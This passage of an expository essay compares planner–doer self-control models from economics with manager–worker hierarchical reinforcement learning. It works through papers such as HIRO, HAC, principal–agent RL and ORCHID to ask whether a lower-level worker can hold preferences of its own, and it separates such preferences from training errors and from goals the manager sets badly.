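A weakness of the branch, they note, is that it depends on the manager getting useful feedback. When the outside reward is rare, the manager may learn too little to set goals that help train the worker. Some recent systems therefore give the manager an extra reward. In *Incorporating Spatial Information into Goal-Conditioned Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Graph Representations* (2025), this reward encourages goals that are not too hard to reach from the current position.

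In *S3*, Srivastava and Jerath (2026) reward the manager for choosing goals that its worker reaches predictably. In their example, the manager can predict with confidence that its worker will reach a nearby hallway junction, but not that it will squeeze through a narrow doorway, so it would prefer the junction. They designed the extra reward to change how quickly the manager finds its best policy without changing which policy is best. In three navigation tasks with a simulated four-legged robot, the method outperformed two established ones.

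Designers have also relaxed reward hiding. *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2017), for instance, lets the worker learn from the outside reward as well as the one the manager assigns. According to Klissarov and colleagues, nobody has thoroughly examined how best to combine the two rewards.

### How far the likeness goes

In both the planner–doer model and manager–worker reinforcement learning, only the lower level acts. The doer does all the consuming and the worker makes all the moves, so the planner and the manager can achieve their goals only through the level below.

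The upper level also works on a longer time scale. Another textbook called *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) describes a drone whose lower level acts every 0.03 seconds. Over a 30-second mission, the lower level makes 1,000 decisions, while a manager that sets a new goal every three seconds makes only ten.

This difference in pace can give the manager a longer horizon even if both levels discount in the same way. Suppose each has a discount factor of 0.95 per decision, which gives a horizon of about 20 decisions. If the worker decides at every step and the manager once every ten steps, the worker's horizon is about 20 steps and the manager's is about 200. In Fudenberg and Levine's models, by contrast, the doer's shorter horizon comes from heavier discounting. This worker is closer to the doer in their 2012 model than to the fully myopic doer.

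The planner and the manager also both adjust their plans to the level below. The planner in the saving example settled for some overspending because of what the doer wants, while Srivastava and Jerath's manager settles for the junction because of what the worker can do. A more skilled worker would make the doorway a good choice, but a doer that was better at spending would be no easier to restrain.

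A smaller difference is that each period has a new doer, while the same worker pursues successive goals and keeps what it has learned.

The largest difference is where the lower level's reward comes from. A planner has to work with the utility function its doer already has, whereas in the pure feudal design the manager's choice of goal and the designer's formula entirely determine the worker's reward. Dayan and Hinton end their paper with the joke that they have turned the rat's mind into "a hierarchy of little Skinners", after B. F. Skinner, the psychologist who trained animals with rewards. Skinner's food pellets worked because the rats were already hungry, while a feudal worker pursues its numerical reward only because the designer built it to learn from it.

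## The argument that the two conflicts differ in kind

The difference in where the lower level's wants come from suggests an argument that the robot at the west door and the employee with her April wages have different problems, however similar they look. The argument has four premises:

1. A self-control conflict needs a lower party whose preferences do not come from the upper party.
2. Doers are such parties.
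3. A worker's only objective is the one its manager assigns.
4. A worker that had learned perfectly would therefore do what its manager asked.

If these claims are true, a worker that departs from its instructions has made an error, which better or longer training would correct. Practice would not correct a doer, because the doer already does exactly what it wants.

Shefrin and Thaler borrow two terms from McIntosh that make the contrast measurable. External autonomy is the best a person could do if her doers followed the plan, and internal autonomy is the best she can do given that they won't. For the saver at g = 1 these are 7.82 and 7.30, and no amount of practice at saving narrows the gap of 0.52. A robot can also fall short of the best it could do, but if the argument is right, its shortfall shrinks as its worker learns.

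### Testing the premises

If "party" means no more than a ranking of options, the first premise doesn't exclude theories with only one self, such as Gul and Pesendorfer's. In their theory, a person has one self but two rankings, u and v, and u doesn't determine v. Two rankings don't always conflict, though, since they may always put the same option first. Accordingly, *A Review of Economic Dual-Self Modelling* (Embrey, 2019) describes dual-self theory as allowing several decision criteria that may conflict.

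The premise also needs an addition, because planners do change their doers' preferences. Guilt changes them but reduces enjoyment. Shefrin and Thaler also mention moral suasion, in which a planner persuades the doer to see saving as good in itself, so that saving is immediately pleasant. If a planner could do this to every doer, instantly and without any drawback, the person would never have a self-control problem, even though the doers started with rival wants. So a conflict requires a lower party that starts with wants of its own, and some limit on the upper party's power to change them or some drawback to using it.

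Doers meet both conditions, even in Fudenberg and Levine's 2006 model, where the planner has something like a manager's power over what the lower level wants. They assume that for every action there is some degree of self-control that would get the doer to take it. (Without this assumption, the cost of controlling some actions could be infinite, which they say would bring the model closer to one of addiction.) But the planner incurs a cost whenever it uses this power.

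The premise that a worker has only its assigned objective holds for pure feudal workers because their designers build them that way. *SCOPE* (2025) describes a manager–worker system for tasks in text environments, whose designers train the manager by reinforcement learning to reach the final goal as often as possible. During this training, a simulation of the trained worker checks whether the worker could reach, within a set number of steps, each subgoal the manager considers. The check tests only the worker's ability and doesn't test whether it would pursue a different objective.

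A manager sets only part of its worker's objective, because the designer chooses the reward formula. This does not weaken the argument if the formula refers only to the manager's goal, as the distance reward does. But some designers add a term for something else, which makes the premise false for their workers.

The argument requires only that doers' wants be independent of the planner, and wants that have causes can still rival the planner's. One could reply that doers' wants have an outside source too, since evolution and upbringing gave people their taste for sugar, but the planner had no say in that.

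The last premise concerns a worker that learns perfectly, which nobody has built. Such a worker would collect as much of its assigned reward as possible, but it would reach the goal the manager set only if the reward formula captures that goal. The manager may also set the wrong goal. A worker that reaches it would then still fail to deliver the parcel, but not because of a conflict between the two.

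A more serious problem is that a trained worker may not pursue what its designers trained it on. Training might leave it with a drive towards something that merely tended to accompany its assigned reward. The third premise could then be true of the training but false of the trained worker. The argument avoids this problem for workers whose behaviour tracks their assigned reward in every situation, but how many workers are like that is an open question.

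### One form for both models

The planner–doer model and the manager–worker design can both be written in one form. The lower level picks the action a that maximises

B(a) + M(a),

where B is its baseline utility and M is whatever the upper level adds. The upper level chooses M to maximise

U(a) − K(M),

where U is the value it puts on the resulting action and K is what adding M costs it.

Principal–agent reinforcement learning, which applies contract theory to learning programs, uses a version of this. In *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues, 2024), the agent's reward at each step is r(s, a) + b(o), where r(s, a) is what the agent gets from taking action a in situation s, and b(o) is what the principal pays it if the outcome is o. The principal sees the outcome but not the action, and receives its own reward for the outcome minus the payment.

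| Lower level | Baseline utility | What the upper level adds | What this costs the upper level |
|---|---|---|---|
| The saver's first doer | ln c_1, highest when it spends all 100 | Guilt | g × (ln 100 − ln c_1) |
| Ivanov and colleagues' agent | Minus the cost of its effort | A payment for success | The payment |
| Pure feudal worker | The same for every action | Assigned reward | Nothing |

The feudal pair ends up like the saver at g = 0, who splits her money evenly and would give up nothing for a lock, but for a different reason. The saver's doer still wants to spend all 100, and her planner loses nothing by overruling it. The worker has no preference of its own to overrule, so its manager would give up nothing even if g were large. The two pairs behave the same while the upper level is in charge. When it stops adding anything, the doer spends the 100, while the worker has no reason to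 do one thing rather than another.

In all of these models, the upper level needs almost no incentive to direct an indifferent lower level. Ivanov and colleagues assume that an agent that is indifferent between two actions takes the one the principal prefers. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Contractual Reinforcement Learning*, make the same assumption and point out that the principal could guarantee it with a vanishingly small payment. Fudenberg and Levine assume much the same of the doer. It conflicts with the planner only when it has money to spend, so the saver needed no self-control to arrange the lock beforehand.

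### What an agent's own costs do

Ivanov and colleagues give an example with two rounds of decisions, but a single round is enough to show where the conflict comes from. An agent can make an effort, which lowers its own reward by 0.8, or do nothing, which leaves its reward unchanged. It succeeds nine times in ten with effort and once in ten without. A success is worth 14/9, or about 1.56, to the principal.

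With no payment, the agent does nothing and the principal gets about 0.16 on average. If the principal offers a payment p for each success, the agent gets 0.9p − 0.8 on average from making the effort and 0.1p from doing nothing, so it makes the effort only if p is at least 1. At p = 1, the principal receives 0.9 × 14/9 = 1.4 on average, pays out 0.9, and keeps 0.5.

The principal pays the agent 0.9, of which 0.8 covers the agent's effort. It pays the other 0.1 because it can't see the effort and has to pay for results. If it could watch the agent, it would pay 0.8 and keep 0.6.

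Now suppose the agent doesn't mind effort. Without payment, it is indifferent between trying and not trying, so a tiny reward for success is enough to make it try. The principal keeps almost all of the 1.4, even though it still can't see what the agent does. Hidden action hurts the principal only when the agent has a reason to exploit being unobserved, which is why a feudal manager can safely ignore the details of its worker's route.

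In between, the required payment rises steadily with the agent's effort cost. At an effort cost of 0.4, the principal has to pay 0.5 per success and keeps 0.95. At 1.2, it would have to pay 1.5 and would keep only 0.05, so it does better to let the agent do nothing, much as the saver's planner tolerates some overspending.

These figures depend on a rule that payments can't be negative. Wu and colleagues impose the same rule because without it the principal's problem has a trivial solution. In the example, if the agent couldn't leave, the principal would threaten to take 1 from it for every failure. The agent would dislike effort as much as before, but it would be as willing to make the effort as it was at p = 1, and the principal would pay nothing.

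A feudal worker is in roughly this position. The distance reward is never above zero, and the worker can't opt out. Its designer could also multiply every assigned reward by 100 at no cost, which would outweigh any moderate preference the worker had. Ivanov and colleagues criticise research on reward shaping, which means adjusting learning agents' rewards to change their behaviour, for usually assuming this kind of control over every agent's training and overlooking the cost of the intervention. A manager's freedom from control costs is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. The worker could have no preferences of its own, or it could have preferences that the manager can override at no cost.

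Principal–agent reinforcement learning also shows that learning programs can be rivals. Ivanov and colleagues tested their method on the Coin Game, in which two agents collect red and blue coins on a 7-by-7 grid. Each agent gets five times as much reward for coins of its own colour, so the pair does best if each leaves the other's coins alone, but each gains a little by taking them. A learned principal gave the agents extra reward for behaving better, which raised their total reward well above what a simpler, hand-written scheme achieved with the same subsidy. These agents learn by a modern form of Q-learning, the method Dayan and Hinton's managers used in the maze, but they need incentives to cooperate because their designers gave them separate rewards.

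They also plan ahead. Wu and colleagues' agent will take an action that is worse for it now to reach a situation where it can earn more later, but its conflict with the principal remains. Their example is an internet platform that wants high-quality content from creators who want to keep their production costs down. A creator may plan as far ahead as the platform does and still prefer to make cheap videos.

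### Donuts, kale and standard algorithms

Peysakhovich (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, shows that an agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning to maximise one reward can contain a conflict. The model has a fast, automatic system and a slow, deliberate one, which correspond to the doer and the planner. For example, a person on a diet chooses between a donut and a kale smoothie. The doer's reward is 1 for the donut and 0 for the kale, while the planner's is −1 for the donut and 1 for the kale. Making the doer accept less than its favourite carries a penalty of ψ times the reward it loses, so ψ plays the same role as Fudenberg and Levine's g.

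If the person is about to eat, the donut is worth −1 to the planner and the kale 1 − ψ, so the person picks the kale only if ψ is at most 2. If the snack is for tomorrow, each system multiplies its rewards by its own discount factor, γ₂ for the planner and a smaller γ₁ for the doer. The donut is then worth −γ₂ and the kale γ₂ − ψγ₁, so the person picks the kale only if ψ is at most 2γ₂/γ₁.

That limit is 3.3 with the discount factors Peysakhovich uses in a later experiment, 0.99 and 0.6. Someone with a ψ of 3 eats a donut today but commits to kale for tomorrow. If the choice is for two days ahead, the limit rises to about 5.4, because the doer values a donut that far away even less.

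In the experiment, a simulated agent with a ψ of 5 walks across a grid that contains one donut and one kale smoothie. From the starting corner, the doer's ideal plan is to grab the donut, and the planner's is to take the shortest path to the smoothie. The agent instead reaches the smoothie by a detour that keeps away from the donut. In one version, the doer expects to get its way at every later step, so each step past a nearby donut requires self-control, and the agent stays very far from the donut. In another version, the doer foresees that the planner will overrule it, and the agent passes exactly one step from the donut.

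For the wide-berth version, a standard algorithm first works out the doer's ideal plan. It then subtracts the control cost from the planner's reward and solves the resulting problem in the ordinary way. The finished agent maximises a single reward, but that reward contains two sets of preferences that disagree. A feudal system has the opposite arrangement, with separate rewards for two levels and no baseline for them to disagree about. Counting rewards therefore won't reveal whether there is a conflict, and neither will the name of the algorithm. (The version with a foreseeing doer does leave a mathematical trace. Because the two discount factors differ, no single value function of the usual kind describes the agent's policy, although an adapted algorithm can still find it.)

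Behaviour can also be misleading. Peysakhovich simulated 50 walks for each version of the agent and used inverse reinforcement learning to infer from them what the agent liked. A method that assumed a single consistent decision-maker inferred that both versions liked donuts, because agents that started near the donut ate it. An assistant relying on that inference would offer donuts to people who were trying to avoid them. When the method instead assumed the right kind of two-system agent, it inferred that only the doer liked donuts. But it was given the true discount factors, among other advantages, so its inferences are likely to be less accurate for real people or for a worker whose structure nobody has written down.

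Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that any measurement of a system's agency, its capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal, depends on a frame of reference. Whether the worker has a baseline plausibly depends on one too. If the distance formula counts as part of the worker, the worker has a permanent preference for being near its target. If the formula belongs to the upper level, the worker has no baseline. The argument relies on placing the formula in the upper level, which seems reasonable before training, when a designer can replace the formula without having to overcome anything in the worker. The case for this placement is weaker after training, because the old formula has shaped the worker's learned values.

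### A doer with the planner's tastes

Fudenberg and Levine's doer is an awkward example of a rival, because it has the same tastes as the planner and differs only in its horizon. Workers also often have shorter horizons than their managers. If a short horizon is enough to make the doer a rival, it should be enough to make a worker one.

The doer's horizon counts as one of its own preferences because it changes how the doer ranks its options. If cake gives 5 units of utility tonight, and fruit gives 3 tonight and 4 more tomorrow, the planner ranks the fruit first because it counts both days. The doer ranks the cake first even if it knows about tomorrow's benefit, because it counts only tonight.

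The doer's short horizon causes trouble because something nearby already attracts it. A feudal worker that can look only three steps ahead is attracted to nothing nearby until the manager sets a target there. The manager can therefore make up for the worker's short horizon by leading it across the building with a series of close targets. If a planner could make the fruit the only source of pleasure tonight and the walk the only one tomorrow, its short-sighted doers would cause no trouble either. A short horizon produces rivalry when the lower level pursues a reward the upper level didn't choose, as a worker does when it also receives the outside reward directly.

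### A planner that cares about its doers

Another difference points in the opposite direction. A planner's objective includes its doers' well-being, while a manager's objective gives no weight to its worker's reward. One could conclude that the planner and doer are partners, and that if either pair is in conflict, it is the manager and worker.

Caring about someone doesn't remove a disagreement with them. A parent who takes away a child's third ice cream is acting for the child, but the two still disagree. Because the planner values the current doer's enjoyment, guilt that spoils a meal is a loss to the planner as well as the doer. The bank owner doesn't care whether the loan officer enjoys his work, but he still has to pay him, so conflict doesn't depend on benevolence. A harsher planner that ignored the current doer's enjoyment would lose nothing by using guilt, so it would use more of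 it, and the doer would still want to spend.

### Whether an assigned reward is already a desire

Some philosophers think that desire consists in a certain relation to reward. If so, a worker that earns reward at the east door may already desire to be there. Timothy Schroeder proposed such a theory in his 2004 book *Three Faces of Desire* and later developed it with Nomy Arpaly. *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober 2024) describes their view that to desire something for its own sake is to constitute it as a reward, and that a reward is whatever triggers a particular kind of learning.

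The theory is appealing partly because it separates wanting from merely doing. Pober describes Warren Quinn's case of a man who turns on every radio he comes across but gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for it. He doesn't seem to want the radios on, although he reliably acts as if he did. The theory is consistent with this because it requires more than a disposition to act. It doesn't require consciousness, though. In *Can machines have desires?*, Tan applies it to a common type of reinforcement learning program and concludes that such programs can plausibly have desires.

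Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, reaches a related view without a theory of desire, arguing that a system is an agent with goals if it has learned to produce its outputs because of what they lead to later. A program that learns to play video games for points qualifies, because it learns to make moves that score nothing now but open up higher scores, while a program that learns to label photographs from a list of correct answers does not. Because agency depends on how a program learned, a second program trained merely to copy the game-playing program's moves would not be an agent, even if it played identically. An agent that stops learning after its training keeps its goals. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, adds that programs that use a model of the world to plan ahead may even act for reasons.

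The step from reward to desire is open to doubt. A reviewer of Schroeder's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that the argument confuses two meanings of "reward". Ordinarily a reward is something deserved or worked for, but psychologists use the word for whatever reinforces behaviour, whether or not anyone notices. The reviewer also finds it implausible that, on Schroeder's account, a hungry child reaching for a roll wants it only as a means to keeping bodily levels such as blood sugar steady.

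Even if the theory is right, it is compatible with the argument about workers, which requires only that a worker have no desires *independent* of its manager's. The argument even needs the worker to have something like a goal, because without one, the robot would be no more mistaken in going to the west door than a ball that rolled there. Butlin's account supplies the standard by which the robot has made a mistake.

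The theory does change how the worker's desire is described. The worker's assigned goal may change every few seconds, whereas the desires Schroeder has in mind are lasting states that a person keeps even while asleep. Only meeting whichever goal the manager has set stays rewarding throughout. So the pure worker does have one permanent desire, which comes from its designer and can't conflict with the manager's instructions.

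Pober's revision raises more problems for the argument. He describes a reward system as tracking both the reward it receives and the reward it expects, and learning from the difference. Arpaly and Schroeder identify desires with the received reward, while Pober identifies them with the expected reward. They disagree about addiction, in which the brain persistently expects more reward from a drug than the drug delivers. Arpaly and Schroeder consider this a faulty prediction that doesn't come from what the addict intrinsically desires, so it can reduce responsibility. Pober instead locates the addict's desire in that expectation.

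The same choice arises for Dayan and Hinton's maze agent, which kept searching the goal's old location after they moved the goal. If desire follows received reward, the agent was mistaken about where to find what it wanted, but if desire follows expected reward, it may have wanted, for a while, to go to the old location. Further experience corrected the agent, so in that case it matters little whether we call its behavior a mistake or a desire. A worker whose false expectations were never corrected would be harder to classify.

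### Three tests for a preference of its own

The common form B + M suggests ways to look for a baseline without deciding how many selves or desires a system has. One is the reassignment test, in which the assigned goal is changed to see whether the behaviour follows. Suppose Ana was supposed to fetch tea but brought coffee, and is now asked for coffee. She will bring tea if she had mixed up the jars, but coffee again if she prefers it. Similarly, a robot that confuses two doors goes to the wrong one under either order, whereas a robot with a pull towards the west door goes west whether it is ordered east or west.

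The test should not be run too early, because the maze agent would have failed it at first and passed it later. It can also miss a preference that the upper level overrides without any loss, like that of the saver's doer at g = 0. To detect such a preference, a tester could reward both doors equally. If the worker kept choosing the farther door after enough practice with each, that would suggest it had a preference of its own.

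Another test is whether a command must overcome resistance. If a worker can easily find the east door but goes there only when the assigned reward rises from 1 to 5, the difference roughly measures whatever was holding it back. People knowingly accept unpleasant consequences to overcome such resistance. Shefrin and Thaler mention a drug that makes alcoholics sick as soon as they drink, which would make sense for someone trying to resist alcohol but not for someone who drank it by mistake. In Fudenberg and Levine's 2012 model, the cost of self-control also depends on how much of it a person has used recently, whereas nothing in a pure feudal design would make later commands harder to carry out than earlier ones.

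An extra payment isn't always a sign of rivalry, though. Ivanov and colleagues let their principal pay the agent slightly more than the calculated minimum, which they call nudging, because the principal's estimates of the agent's rewards contain errors and an agent close to indifference may choose a different action. A tester should therefore wait until learning has settled, then measure how much reward it takes to change what the worker does. The measure should count that reward regardless of who supplies it, because a manager gives up nothing by assigning reward.

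The remaining test is whether the upper level would benefit from commitment. Here too, errors can look like preferences. If the robot goes to the west door by mistake on 10 runs out of 100, bolting that door could save up to 10 deliveries. If training cuts the mistakes to 1 in 100, the bolt could save at most 1. The saver's lock, by contrast, is worth 23 of her 100 however skilled she becomes with money.

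Adding a good option does not help someone who would still choose the tempting one. Peysakhovich points out that a person with a ψ above 2 would pay nothing to have kale added to tomorrow's lunch, because she would still eat the donut. If her ψ is also below 3.3, with the same discount factors as before, she would pay to have the donut replaced with kale. Someone who ate donuts only because nothing else was available would just need kale to be added.

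A system that never uses commitment may still contain a conflict. The economists Ericson and Laibson note that people can give special weight to the present without any preference for commitment. Some may not foresee the temptation, and others may want to keep their options open in case circumstances change. Similarly, a manager that never restricts its worker's options may have an obedient worker, or it may not yet have learned that it needs to restrict them.

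## Failures that involve no rival preference

Suppose the delivery robot stops at the west door although its worker has no preference of its own for that door. The cause depends on what the manager ordered. If the order was "go to the east door", the worker made a learning error, which is a mismatch between what training rewards and what the worker does. Better or longer training would fix it. If the order was "go to the west door" and the parcel was for someone at the east door, the worker did its job, but the manager gave it a mis-set goal, one that doesn't serve the manager's purpose even when the worker fully meets it.

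The two are often tangled together, because a manager that is still learning will set bad goals. But they need different repairs.

### The same zero for two reasons

At the start of training, a worker can hardly carry out any order, but the manager is already learning from the outside reward. Suppose the manager sends the robot to the right desk and the robot falls over on the way, then sends it to an empty storeroom and it gets there. The outside reward is 0 both times. As Kreidieh, Berseth and colleagues (2019) point out in *Inter-Level Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, the manager can't tell a poor goal from a good goal that the worker failed to reach.

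Their remedy is to add a small share of the worker's reward to the manager's objective. Suppose the worker's assigned reward came to −20 on the way to the desk and −3 on the way to the storeroom, and the share is one percent. The manager's scores for the two orders are now −0.20 and −0.03, so they are no longer equal. At first this favours the storeroom, which is the wrong place, but once the worker can reach the desk, an outside reward of 1 easily outweighs the difference. In their experiments the share ranged from 0.5 to 2 percent. One of the tasks was a simulated highway on which a program controls some of the cars to smooth out stop-and-go traffic. Their method raised average speeds there, while the other methods they tried did no better than leaving all the cars to simulated human drivers.

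Counting the worker's reward mainly gives the manager information about what the worker can do, and the worker still earns its own reward only by meeting the manager's goal. The remedy therefore doesn't show that the two had been at odds, though Kreidieh and colleagues might suggest this by calling it cooperation and describing the two levels as independent actors with separate problems to solve. It does make the manager look a little more like a planner that cares about its doers.

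### Orders whose meaning changes

A worker that is still learning also responds differently to the same order as training continues. Gürtler, Büchler and Martius (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning With Timed Subgoals*, compare this to a manager and a worker whose words keep changing meaning. The worker's changing responses make the manager's old records misleading, but discarding them would mean collecting far more experience.

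HIRO, the 2018 system from Nachum and colleagues that introduced the distance reward described earlier, deals with this by rewriting the old orders. Suppose that early in training the manager ordered the robot to go three metres east. The clumsy worker instead ended up one metre east and one metre north, where the right desk happened to be, and the manager recorded a reward of 1 for the order "three metres east". The current worker would follow that order in a straight line and miss the desk, so the record no longer matches what the order produces.

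HIRO keeps the old movements and reward but may replace the order that goes with them. It compares ten candidates: the original order, the displacement the robot made, and eight others drawn at random around that displacement. It picks the one that would make the current worker most likely to repeat the old movements. Here that is probably "one metre east and one metre north", so the manager now has a correct record of how to reach the desk.

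Nachum and colleagues tested how much their correction matters by leaving it out. A simulated four-legged robot still did quite well on the easier tasks, but much worse on two harder ones, in which it had to push a block out of its way or push one into a chasm and walk across. They also tried training the worker alone for two million steps and then freezing it, which keeps the meaning of every order fixed. Freezing the worker hurt performance on the harder navigation tasks, where it needs to learn new movements as it reaches new parts of the course. But on a simpler task of gathering apples, this approach worked better than HIRO, and they concluded that their correction was "still not perfect".

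*Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight* (Levy, Platt and colleagues, 2017) introduced a system called Hierarchical Actor-Critic, or HAC. If the manager orders the robot to go to place A and the robot ends up at place B, HAC records that the manager ordered B. A perfect worker ordered to go to B would have produced the same record. The manager can therefore learn which sequence of places leads to the final goal without waiting for the worker to improve. HAC rates an order by what a perfect worker would do with it, whereas HIRO rates it by what the current worker would do. HAC did much better than HIRO in three simulated robot tasks.

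HAC's records never show the worker failing, so the manager learns nothing about A and may go on ordering it indefinitely if it overestimates A's value. Levy and colleagues therefore added tests. On a fraction of orders, the worker has to follow its current policy exactly, without its usual random exploration. If it does not reach the target within its allotted number of steps, say five, the manager receives a penalty of −5. They also tried penalising every miss, including those during exploration, but this worked much worse, since a miss during exploration is weak evidence of what the worker can do.

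Rewriting orders in this way would hide a rival preference as thoroughly as it hides a lack of skill, so the rewritten records are poor evidence of whether a worker disobeys. For example, if a worker always went to the west door, HAC without the tests would change every "east" order into a "west" order that the worker had carried out perfectly.

Hindsight also fails when the world changes on its own. Suppose a platform passes the end of a corridor at step 10, and an untrained worker needs 10 steps to get there. The order "go to the end of the corridor" then puts the robot on the platform. After more practice, the worker gets there in 6 steps, finds no platform and hands control back to the manager, whose plan no longer works. The system as a whole got worse because the worker got better at what it was trained to do. HAC's records don't help, because the robot did reach the place it was sent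 to.

Gürtler and colleagues solve this by adding a time to the manager's order. The worker earns its reward only if it is in the right place at the right time, so a faster worker gains nothing by arriving early. Their method learned all three tasks they designed with moving elements, while an earlier method failed to find a stable solution. Their proof that old records stay accurate assumes that the robot has no effect on the moving parts, which is roughly true of a tennis player between shots.

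### Orders the worker cannot carry out

More recent work has found that hindsight harms learning at the upper level when many goals are out of reach. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Strict Subgoal Execution*. Suppose the manager orders the robot to a spot it can't reach, and the robot gets stuck halfway. Hindsight records each place it passed as one the manager might have ordered. None of these records shows that the original order was bad, so the manager keeps issuing orders like it, and a journey that needs three decisions may take dozens. When the robot finally reaches its goal, the credit is spread over so many decisions that the useful ones get little more than the rest.

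Their system gives the manager credit for an order only if the worker reaches the place ordered. Failure also ends the run, so the manager loses whatever it could have earned later. A separate record credits the last point on the route that the robot did reach. From these two records, the manager learns roughly where the worker's ability ends. The system also plans around places where the robot has often got stuck, even if the route is longer.

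In the hardest maze, a simulated four-legged robot had to collect two keys in the right order and then go to a final goal. The trained system did this with three orders, one for each stop. Hwang and colleagues then removed its parts one at a time. Every removal made it worse, but it failed to learn the task at all only when they went back to hindsight at the upper level or dropped the records of failures. HIRO made limited progress in most of the further tests with randomly placed goals. Hwang and colleagues attribute this to its fixed schedule for issuing orders and its weak exploration, so the result doesn't count specifically against relabelling.

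A worker that could reach a corner of the maze but strongly preferred to stay away from it would leave the same records as one that kept falling over there, and the manager would learn to avoid the corner in either case. The worker's reward suggests that these failures came from a lack of ability. It is 0 when the worker is close enough to its current waypoint and −1 otherwise, so training gives it no reason to prefer any other place.

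### Training both levels on what worked

If the manager's goals don't suit the worker's abilities, one can change the goals, the worker or both. *Online Self-Training for Co-Adaptation in Hierarchical Diffusion Policies*, by Grislain, Kappel and colleagues (2026), describes ORCHID, a system that changes both. It controls a simulated robot arm at a table with blocks, a drawer, a sliding door and lights. Given an instruction such as "push the red block to the left", the upper level generates pictures of how the scene should look at successive stages. The lower level produces the movements that should lead from one picture to the next.

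Both levels first learn to imitate recordings of people operating the arm. The system then attempts many tasks, keeps the successful runs, and trains both levels on those as well. Neither level learns from an assigned reward. In the added training, the upper level learns from pictures of scenes that the lower level reached, and the lower level learns from movements that worked with the upper level's plans. After three rounds, the share of trials in which the robot completed five tasks in a row rose from 29.2 to 71.3 percent.

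Grislain and colleagues also measured the "reachability error", their term for the average distance between the pictures the upper level planned and the scenes the robot reached. It fell in every round by all three methods they used to compare pictures. The upper level could have been planning more realistic scenes, the lower level could have been getting better at producing them, or both. To separate these effects, they trained new versions of each level on the successful runs from the first round, using the same amount of data as in the original recordings, and tried every combination of old and new levels.

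| Upper level | Lower level | Five tasks in a row | Reachability error, all pictures | Reachability error, last picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 29.0% | 12.3 | 16.7 |
| New | Old | 24.4% | 11.4 | 14.6 |
| Old | New | 33.4% | 12.8 | 15.6 |
| New | New | 34.7% | 12.6 | 12.8 |

The errors in the table are pixel-by-pixel differences between the pictures. Changing only the upper level made its plans easier to reach, yet the robot completed fewer tasks. Grislain and colleagues attribute this to the pictures leaving out things that matter, such as the angle at which the arm should grip a block. The old lower level had learned which grip went with a human operator's scenes, and the new plans no longer looked like those scenes. Changing both levels gave the best success rate, but it clearly reduced the error only for the last picture in each plan.

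The new lower level worked better with the upper level but slightly worse with pictures from other sources. When both versions received correct pictures from human demonstrations, the new one completed 87.6 percent of single tasks and the old one 90.0 percent. With equal data, the total gain was less than 6 percentage points, so most of the rise to 71.3 percent depended on more data and further rounds.

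Some of the early failures could have been taken for a preference. On tasks that involved pushing or turning a block in a given direction, the original system succeeded 50 to 60 percent of the time, and Grislain and colleagues describe it as choosing the direction almost at random. Those figures alone don't show this, since an arm that always pushed left would also succeed on about half of the tasks. But after three rounds, the system succeeded at least 85 percent of the time on every type of task except stacking, which an arm with a lasting preference for the left could not have done. Grislain and colleagues also found plans in which the upper level's pictures showed the arm pushing the block the wrong way, so the lower level had received the wrong goal.

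More training doesn't always fix even plain errors. When Grislain and colleagues started another robot with only ten demonstrations per task, it almost never managed to stack one block on another. It therefore had few successful stacking runs to learn from, and further rounds of training improved its stacking little, although its success at lifting and pushing blocks rose to about 80 percent. Correcting such errors may require a different kind of experience.

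### A capable lower level with bad targets

Caselli, Massafra and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, examined a case in which most of the fault lay with the upper level. They started from LeWorldModel, a program that uses a learned model to predict how a scene will change. It searches for a series of movements whose predicted result is close to a picture of the goal. They kept this program frozen and added an upper level that sets intermediate targets for it, calling the combination Hi-LeWM. The main test was PushT, a task in which the program has to push a T-shaped block into position.

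The table shows how often each version succeeded when the goal was 25, 50 or 75 steps away.

| Version | 25 steps | 50 steps | 75 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original program, one level | 94.0% | 52.7% | 18.0% |
| Upper level added | 89.3% | 38.7% | 15.3% |
| Upper level constrained | 88.7% | 48.7% | 32.7% |
| Constrained, with a fixed list of targets | 70.7% | 64.0% | 22.0% |

Adding an upper level made the program worse at all three distances, including the longer ones where it was supposed to help. To find out which level was at fault, Caselli and colleagues replaced the upper level's targets with correct ones taken from recordings of successful runs. At 50 steps, the success rate rose from 38.7 to 73.3 percent. The lower level was unchanged, so many of the earlier failures were due to the upper level's targets. Even with correct targets, the lower level still failed in about a quarter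 of the runs.

The upper level had been searching for targets that looked good according to its own model. Its predictions for the final stage matched the goal about twenty times more closely than predictions based on real movements matched the scenes they were meant to predict. Its predictions for the first stage were about four times worse. The search had found weak spots in the model, where an impossible first step seemed to lead to an excellent finish. The lower level then received that impossible first step as its target. When Caselli and colleagues turned these targets back into pictures, the pictures were blurred and didn't match any arrangement the block could easily reach.

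Keeping the search close to movements that appeared in the training data improved results. At 50 steps, setting a list of targets at the start and following it unchanged also helped. At 75 steps, the fixed list made results worse, presumably because mistakes add up over a longer plan and the system had no way to correct them. Training both levels together brought no measurable gain.

These numbers come from three sets of 50 attempts, so differences of a few points mean little. Results also varied by task. On a cube-moving task, the version with an unconstrained upper level did at least as well as the original program at all three distances. Caselli and colleagues note that another group got much better results on PushT with a larger model, so they don't regard their findings as evidence of a general limit on hierarchy.

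The lower level here searches for movements with a frozen model instead of learning from an assigned reward, so it isn't a worker in the usual sense and can't have acquired a new preference during the experiment. That makes the experiment a clean demonstration that an upper level can halve the success rate of an unchanged lower level just by setting bad targets.

### Leaving the room quickly

Many of Hi-LeWM's targets were bad partly because they were unreachable. A goal can also be wrong even if it is clear and easy to reach.

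Suppose a robot is in a room with two doors, and its final target is outside. The near door is 3 steps away and 10 steps from the target, while the far door is 5 steps away and only 4 from the target. The manager's order is "leave the room quickly", and the worker gets a reward of −1 for every step until the robot is out. A perfectly trained worker takes the near door, so the robot reaches its target in 13 steps instead of 9.

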